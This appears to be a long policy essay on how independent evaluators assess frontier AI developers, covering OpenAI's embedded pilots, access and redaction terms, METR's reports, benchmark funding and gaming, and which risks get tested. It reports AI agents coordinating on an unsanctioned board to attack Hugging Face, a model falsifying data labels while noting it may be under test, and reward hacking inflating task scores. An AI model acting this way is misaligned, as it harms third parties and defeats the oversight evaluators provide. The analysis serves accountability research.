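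Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would vet outsiders before giving them access to unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refuses, but the published terms don't mention reporting which people OpenAI rejects.

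The table compares the main terms.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | What happens inside models during training |
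| Who sets priorities | Four claims set out at the start | METR, within one agreed run | Transluce, within the material OpenAI provides | Unclear, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Access to staff | Pre-approved people; OpenAI must be involved before others talk in detail | Some staff, depending on the work | Some staff, depending on the work | Some staff, depending on the work |
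| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| Right to describe limits | Yes, including OpenAI's refusals to confirm what staff said | Unclear | Yes, including refused requests for access | Unclear |

METR seems to have the most freedom over its own work. It can decide what to look for in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model is trained by rewarding it for good results, and it can change direction as it learns more. But it can't choose to examine a different run, so it could do its job perfectly and still miss the worst behaviour if that happened in a smaller experiment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned.

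Goodfire's agreement is the least like an independent assessment. Its researchers will mainly help OpenAI's own staff make safety improvements, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's recent interest in buying Goodfire gives the company some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, although turning down that much money also suggests that Goodfire's managers value their autonomy.

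Payment seems to be a smaller problem. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors and said no payment depended on the results. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks. METR doesn't charge for its risk assessments either. The evaluators' other funders raise separate questions, and AEF-1 deals with some of them through disclosure. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

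### What OpenAI can remove from a report

The new publication terms are better than the old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's earlier contracts, which required assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. Confidential information included anything assessors produced by using an unreleased model, as well as the terms of the contract. An evaluator that thought the terms were too restrictive might therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to disclose them.

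When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. Legal review can catch an accidental leak of a trade secret, but a communications team normally protects a company's reputation, so its involvement is harder to justify.

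Under the November terms, Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for redactions. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and has authority over the company. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report.

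However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's tests reliably detected deception in a released model but missed it in a more capable internal one, the committee would learn about both results, while the public report could cover only the first. Transluce could say that the restriction had affected its conclusions, but readers might not learn how.

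OpenAI's reason for this is understandable, because results on an unreleased model could reveal to its competitors what the model can do. But the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, where outsiders have had the least access, so readers may learn the least about the newest part of the work.

The right to describe limits partly makes up for redactions. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). An earlier test shows why this right matters. OpenAI gave Apollo three days with a near-final version of its Astra model. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples. Given this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low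 rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Explaining a limit doesn't remove it, of course. A company could keep offering three-day tests, and each report could carry the same honest warning.

### What employees tell evaluators

Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI's general protocols also cover employee discussions and attestation, so the other evaluators may work under a similar rule.

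If an engineer told Apollo that the team had skipped a planned safety test to meet a launch date, Apollo could look for the test in the records it has. If those didn't settle the matter, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI might confirm it, correct a mistake or refuse. If it refused, readers would learn that Apollo had heard something it couldn't use, but probably not what it was.

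The rule has a reasonable justification. Employees get things wrong, and one person's grievance shouldn't become a published finding about the whole company. An official confirmation is also more useful than a rumour because OpenAI would find it hard to disown later.

But the rule will tend to push a report towards things the company has written down or is willing to confirm. Employees are most useful for what nobody wrote down, such as a decision not to look into a worrying result. Asking for an attestation also tells OpenAI what an employee said, which in a small team may reveal who said it.

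OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to. It has approved certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps an evaluator who knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter had asked for private conversations with staff.

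### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's employees had a recent reason to be careful about what they told evaluators. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

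NPR reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI's complaint was about how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. All three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the messages and the investigation's findings. A company can fairly discipline someone for giving an evaluator secrets the evaluator doesn't need, but it could also use a vague confidentiality policy to punish someone for being too helpful.

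The effect on other employees may not depend much on who is right. An engineer who isn't sure what the policy allows will probably say less, and an evaluator can't easily tell when someone has kept an answer short out of caution. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety.

OpenAI's list of approved employees might help, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk to Apollo, but it also gives everyone else a clearer reason not to. OpenAI could reduce the fear by promising not to punish employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith, even if they misjudge what is confidential. The September letter asked companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but employees probably have more to lose than evaluators do.

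### Critics of the pilots and OpenAI's reply

Critics mainly object that the pilots aren't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the Slack messages OpenAI staff send one another. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

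The evaluators' own statements support some of this. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. On the day of the accord, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that external testers need access equivalent to an employee's. It reasoned that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a pilot with narrower access.

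By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If so, the pilot might end with a report that neither clears OpenAI's models nor finds anything wrong with them, though OpenAI could still truthfully say that an independent evaluator had spent four months inside the company.

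Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce's agreement offers some support for that expectation, since both sides intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

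The point about standards is only partly convincing. No binding standard exists, but the AI Evaluator Forum's letter set out conditions two months before the pilots. OpenAI could have adopted them or explained which ones it found unworkable.

OpenAI's better defence is that a narrow question may need only limited access. To judge whether a set of alignment tests is good, Transluce needs the tests, the models and many transcripts. It probably doesn't need to read the whole company's messages, many of which would be private or irrelevant.

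This defence works less well when evaluators don't yet know what to ask. Von Arx values conversations with employees because they "help you find your blind spots". Korbak similarly distinguishes between auditors with an employee's access and auditors hired to do a specific job. An evaluator hired for a specific job can check a claim OpenAI has made about its models, but is less likely to find a problem nobody has made a claim about.

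Mowshowitz is glad the pilots are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but insists they don't meet Altman's commitment. Both points seem right. The pilots are a large improvement on the 2025 contracts, but they are a retreat from the pledge of 12 September unless the later stages turn out to be much broader.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the September pledges. The company promises a METR team "employee-like access". METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for their November assessment, nearly twice as long as Transluce's pilot will last.

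The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic invited METR, wrote its own definition of an independent evaluator and could redact any non-public information from the assessment. Writing in the law and policy journal Just Security, Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, 2026).

Closer access can make a report harder for readers to check. Someone who tests a public chatbot can publish every prompt and answer, but an evaluator inside a company works mostly with non-public information, so the company can ask to redact the best evidence, as Anthropic did in November. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also raises the question of how to make sure that outsiders' access produces useful results.

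The other reason is that METR can't make Anthropic do anything. If it found an unacceptable risk, it could tell the company and, within the redaction rules, the public. A regulator, by contrast, could order a change, and an accreditor could withdraw a certificate. Public criticism can be effective, but a company under pressure to release a model might put up with it.

METR still has some bargaining power. Anthropic has told the public about METR's role, so METR would embarrass the company by leaving and explaining why. A less well-known evaluator would have much less bargaining power.

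### What METR's two reports show

METR has published two assessments in 2026 that a company might have preferred to avoid. The first, in August, covered OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of the report. They used over 70,000 files and messages that the agents posted on their main board, plus roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. METR took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR stated that,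 except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

This is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still publish a damaging report about it. The evidence would be stronger if the attack had been secret. Hugging Face was the victim and the incident was already public, so OpenAI couldn't have hidden it by refusing to cooperate. An evaluator that played down a publicly known attack would also have risked its own reputation.

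METR's November report on Anthropic is more informative in this respect. The public could not independently learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic could have denied METR access. METR still published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. NPR reports that this prompted concern about companies using AI to build ever more powerful AI, and calls for new regulation.

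It's less clear how unwelcome the finding was. Calls for regulation are a problem for a developer, but investors and customers may be pleased that its models are improving twice as fast. A report that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety rules would be a harder test.

Given both reports, METR probably doesn't give companies favourable verdicts in return for access. But these are only two reports from one unusually prominent evaluator, and they can't show what METR would have found if it had looked elsewhere.

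The August investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, with most of the work on the last week. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, it left out earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and repairs. From these, the public might have learned whether OpenAI had missed warnings and whether it had fixed the problem.

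There may have been a harmless reason for leaving them out, since three people with six days on site couldn't examine everything and METR may have preferred to cover one week properly. But a company that wanted to avoid awkward questions could impose much the same limits by allowing only a short visit. Transluce's promise to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused would help readers tell these cases apart. Other evaluators could ask for the same right before agreeing to start.

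## Which AI risks get tested, and who decides

An evaluator can run every test honestly and publish every result but still leave the public badly informed if the tests cover the wrong risks. Suppose an AI model has ten possible dangers, three of them serious, and an evaluator has time to test for five. If the evaluator picks five at random, the chance of missing all three serious dangers is 21 in 252, or about 8 per cent. If the developer suspects which three are serious and has the final say over the list, it can exclude them all, and the evaluator could still accurately report that the model passed five tests.

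Developers rarely have that much knowledge or control. But companies in other industries have steered research towards convenient topics by funding it, and AI companies have some of the same opportunities.

### OpenAI's priorities for outside assessors

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, not only before launch. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the announcement named no partner and set no access terms. A companion document by OpenAI's Lama Ahmad listed four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for the work.

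Constantin explains two terms that the document relies on. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, for instance that the model can't help a beginner make a nerve agent. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company has an activity's risks under control. It must also list the company's assumptions, what the company doesn't know and the dangers that remain.

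The first area is safety cases. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. They would also check whether training rewards a model for deception, getting around restrictions, or reward hacking, which means earning credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide this work by expertise.

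The second area is safeguards. Assessors would try to jailbreak the model to see whether its protections stop it from giving people dangerous new abilities in hacking or biology. They would have "grey box" access, which usually means more information than an ordinary user gets but not a full view of the system. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how AI agents handle access controls and other restrictions under realistic conditions.

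The principles give the company time to fix problems before publication and let it request redactions. Delay makes sense for a security hole, since announcing it early would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that a chatbot makes lonely users lonelier, because no attacker could exploit that and users might want to know immediately.

Assessors have some freedom to depart from OpenAI's list. The document says their access should let them challenge the company's assumptions and "identify risks we may have missed". But an assessor who starts from a company's safety case mostly checks risks the company has already written about. If OpenAI made no claim about emotional dependence, an assessor would have to argue that the safety case was incomplete and then ask for data that nobody had prepared.

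The first assessments are fairly narrow. The November pilots cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI, and none of the four evaluators is assigned to study discrimination, emotional dependence or effects on jobs. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may add other subjects later.

The choice also fits OpenAI's earlier approach. In 2025 OpenAI named biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) as examples of the main areas for independent evaluation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high to give the worst risks enough attention, and that its other protections also cover lesser harms.

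A chatbot whose medical advice put fifty people in hospital each year would fall far below that threshold. The threshold is a reasonable way for a company to set its own priorities, but if outsiders mainly test for catastrophes and OpenAI checks most other harms itself, the harms that users are most likely to experience get the least independent scrutiny.

A company's rules can also determine what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK institute tested safeguards against what OpenAI's policies defined as biological misuse. If those policies allowed some risky kind of answer, a model that gave it would pass. The institute could still criticise the policy, but that criticism would be separate from the test result.

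### Apollo's questions and OpenAI's access

Apollo Research seems to have had an unusually large say in what it would study at OpenAI. On 1 October, six weeks before its pilot began, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that any developer should be able to make about its models:

1. Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developer.
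2. Demanding tests found no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while staff were using it.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning that led to subversion.

The pilot covers the same four areas, as Apollo Research announced in November. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that an evaluator can propose the questions. Apollo and OpenAI had already worked together on scheming, and OpenAI had asked in its September document whether training rewarded deception, so the two organisations may simply have come to worry about the same things.

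Their agreement on the questions didn't settle how much Apollo could examine. By early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI had intended to give and said discussions were continuing (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If Meinke is right, Apollo could address part of the first claim but very little of the other three.

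In Adan and colleagues' terms, Apollo had some design authority but OpenAI kept the infrastructure authority. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this arrangement in its guidance, which lets developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Under this guidance, the developer would normally decide which results would be useful.

### FrontierMath

Companies can also influence what evaluators measure by paying for a new test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that could take specialists hours or days to solve. Existing models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI said that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent.

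The same day, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the FrontierMath paper. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

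Epoch then published clearer terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, but Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50. Epoch later wrote a harder set, Tier 4, disclosed that OpenAI had funded it, and held back 20 of the 48 private problems. In April 2025, Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI may have scored higher because it used more computing power, a different version of the model or a different selection of problems, so the gap didn't show that it had cheated.

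The withheld problems later provided a better check. In January 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 withheld Tier 4 problems and 5 of the other 28. If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers it owned, the model would probably have solved a larger share of those 28 than of the withheld problems.

OpenAI's money clearly helped create a particular test, though there is little reason to think it corrupted the scores. A company has a good reason to pay for a hard mathematics test, since rising scores impress customers and investors. It has less reason to pay for a test of whether its chatbot gives worse advice to people who write poor English, even though an honest evaluator could build one.

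### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

The study found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, as Meta did with 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that Google received 19.2 per cent of the data from the contests and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models that anyone could download together received 29.7 per cent.

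A developer can train a model on the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it did not improve on a test of general knowledge. A company could therefore climb Arena's ranking without making its model much better at anything else.

The Arena's operators objected to parts of the study. They said that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, and that one company submitting more didn't make the system unfair to the rest. They also disputed the study's figures for open models and said that its training experiment used an automated test instead of human votes. The use of an automated test limits what the 49.9 per cent figure shows about the real ranking. The argument that every developer had the same option is weaker, because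 a small laboratory may not know about it or be able to afford 27 versions.

Several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome too. But the Arena's operators did not deny that private testing took place.

Meta's case also shows how the choice of test can affect the product a company submits. Meta advertised the high ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation. That version came second on the Arena, while the version people could download came 32nd. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

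The Arena measures what people like, so a model can win votes with a friendly or flattering answer that is no safer or more accurate. If companies treat the ranking as the main measure of success, they have less reason to work on qualities that a visitor can't judge in a few minutes, even if no company suppresses a safety test.

### AILuminate

AILuminate tests safety directly, and AI companies helped decide what counts as safe. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include many technology companies, released it in December 2024. The working group that developed it included researchers from Stanford, Columbia and Eindhoven, people from civil society groups, and engineers from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia.

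The group chose twelve categories of hazard: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. Some of these are plainly awkward for developers, which suggests that the companies did not design the list to spare themselves all embarrassment.

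MLCommons also protected the test from its own members by keeping half of its 24,000 prompts hidden for official tests. A Google engineer who had helped choose the categories couldn't pass those prompts to the people training Google's models. The other half were for practice, and MLCommons published a sample of 1,200 of them.

Secret prompts don't protect the choice of categories or the grading scale, though. A model is graded "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as a pair of reference models, so a model that gives many unacceptable answers can still be "Good" if the reference models do too. The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than one unacceptable answer in a thousand, and no model achieved it at launch.

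The only model to get the lowest grade in the first results came from a non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI. The grade was probably fair, because this was a research model that its makers hadn't designed with safety in mind.

AILuminate's format leaves out more risks than its choice of categories does. It initially tested single answers to single prompts, so it could catch a chatbot that gives instructions for self-harm but not one that isolates a user from friends over several months. This may be because long conversations are expensive to simulate and hard to score. Transluce's later study of mental health crises shows that large-scale simulation is possible, at least with some help from the companies.

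### The government institutes turn to security

The UK institute's early plans covered AI's effects on society, its misuse, and systems that might escape control. In February 2025, when the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also announced a new team to study how criminals use AI, including to make images of child abuse.

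The government announced its memorandum with Anthropic on the same day, which could suggest that companies wanted the change. A more obvious explanation is political. Earlier that week the US vice-president had criticised excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Ministers were also trying to attract investment, so they may have had both commercial and diplomatic reasons for the change.

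The institute's research changed less than its new name suggested. It later ran large experiments on how well chatbots can change people's political opinions, and in December 2025 it reported that about a third of UK adults surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social contact. The ministers' announcement alone might have led readers to expect the institute to drop both subjects.

The change in the United States was broader. Wired reported in March 2025 that the US institute's parent agency had removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with members of the institute's research consortium, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department told the renamed institute to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for security flaws and hostile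 influence in foreign AI systems. A White House plan in July called for the institute to study how closely Chinese models' outputs match the Chinese government's views.

The institute published its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, comparing three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
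| Agents followed malicious instructions planted in their task | On average 12 times as likely (R1-0528) | Comparison group |
| Repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | 4 times as often | Comparison group |

The first two rows describe weaknesses that matter to anyone using the models. The third is a legitimate question for an American government agency, but the institute ran no matching test of whether American models repeat misleading claims by the US government. It later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Even if each test is accurate, the series could give readers a one-sided idea of which models have problems.

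American developers benefited from the DeepSeek report. OpenAI had told the White House in March that DeepSeek was "state-controlled" and had argued for restrictions on Chinese models. But the government already had many reasons to worry about Chinese technology, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI suggested this evaluation.

### Which harms get fewer tests

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Anka Reuel and colleagues, is the broadest study of the gaps in which AI risks get tested. It draws on 186 reports that developers published when they released models, 183 evaluations published after release, and interviews with developers. Its subjects include bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data.

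Developers' own reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders reported much more on bias and harmful content. But only the developer knows how much energy a training run used, where the data came from and what it paid the people who moderated disturbing material. In the interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

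The study counts only what developers and evaluators published, so it may omit tests that a company ran but never disclosed. Those tests would help the company improve its model, but they wouldn't help outsiders decide whether to trust it.

Adan and colleagues cite another of its findings, that people in poorer countries are underrepresented among evaluators and in the frameworks they use. Their own framework helps explain how this can persist even when a project includes people from those countries. They distinguish between contributing material to a test and setting its rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer. For example, a Kenyan team could translate a test of dangerous advice into Kiswahili without any say in whether it covers mobile-money fraud, which Kenyans are more likely to encounter.

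Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power. Testing in less common languages costs more because models break the text into more pieces and developers charge by the piece. Researchers with little money therefore tend to reuse existing benchmarks, which reflect what other people thought was worth measuring.

Some proposals would broaden what evaluations cover. Brundage and colleagues want audits to examine how a company uses its models internally, how it makes safety decisions, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A few organisations already study harms that get less attention. One of them, the Youth AI Safety Institute, takes money from AI companies, so company funding doesn't always prevent a subject from being studied.

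### Four explanations for the gaps

Company influence is one possible reason evaluators test some risks and neglect others. Government security policy, the views of funders and evaluators, and how easy a risk is to measure could each produce a similar pattern.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies steer evaluators away from awkward subjects | Developers report less on bias and energy use than they used to | AILuminate covers awkward hazards, and OpenAI lets outsiders look for scheming |
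| Governments care most about security | The UK and US institutes changed their priorities after political decisions | Private evaluators were already concentrating on severe risks |
| Funders and evaluators worry most about catastrophe | Several evaluators have ties to people who hold that view | Some charities also pay for work on children and mental health |
| Evaluators test what is easy to measure | A hacking test has a clear result, while loneliness has many causes | Scheming is very hard to measure but gets a lot of attention |

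Ease of measurement is the most innocent explanation and probably accounts for some of the pattern. But even tests with a clear result can be difficult. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the length of task GPT-5.4 could complete fell from about 13 hours of human work to about six after reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking. In one set of hacking tests by the UK institute, a tenfold increase in computing budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent.

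The same playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Yet misalignment is the main subject of the November pilots, so ease of measurement can't explain the choice. A better explanation is the worries that OpenAI's staff and the evaluators share, along with the public alarm after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

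Developers can measure the electricity used in a training run fairly easily with existing methods, so difficulty is an unconvincing excuse if they report less about it than before. Reuel's interviews suggest that company priorities are the reason, but competitors could also learn something about a model's size from the figure, so developers may want to protect that information as much as avoid embarrassment.

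The decline in developers' reporting on bias is harder to interpret. Researchers have had cheap tests for bias for years, so developers could easily run more of them. But many of those tests are poor, and a company might drop one because it no longer measures anything useful. The American government also made fairness a less welcome subject in 2025, but the decline covers a longer period, so the government can't be the whole cause.

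No single explanation fits all these cases. Company influence seems most plausible where a company withholds information it could easily share, or narrows access after agreeing on the questions. It is least plausible for the tests of Chinese models, which the government's own plans are enough to explain.

### What a record of decisions could show

Evaluators could make these explanations easier to tell apart by recording how they choose what to test. Before each evaluation, they could publish a list of the risks they considered, including those they rejected. For each risk, they would record who proposed it, any objections from the company, government or funder, the likely cost, the access needed, and why they accepted or rejected it. They could temporarily withhold details that might help an attacker.

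If three evaluators had funding and a workable method for testing emotional dependence, but all dropped the subject after a developer refused to share data, that would be good evidence of company influence. If they had the data but got inconsistent results in several trial runs, measurement problems would be the better explanation. A written instruction from a minister would point to government policy, and a series of rejected grant applications would point to funders.

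Comparing evaluators would also help. If those that depend on developers for access kept rejecting a subject that equally skilled independent evaluators chose to study, access dependence would be a likely reason. Transluce has promised to report which of its requests OpenAI refuses, which would provide part of the evidence but wouldn't show which requests Transluce decided not to make.

Tests that evaluators never propose are the hardest gap to close, because an evaluator who wants a developer to invite them back may never write down an idea that the developer would find awkward. Evaluators could reduce the problem by taking proposals from people and groups who don't depend on developers for access, such as doctors, teachers and trade unions, and publishing what happened to each proposal. If an evaluator rejected a psychiatrist's proposed test for emotional dependence, the psychiatrist could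 then read the reason and dispute it.
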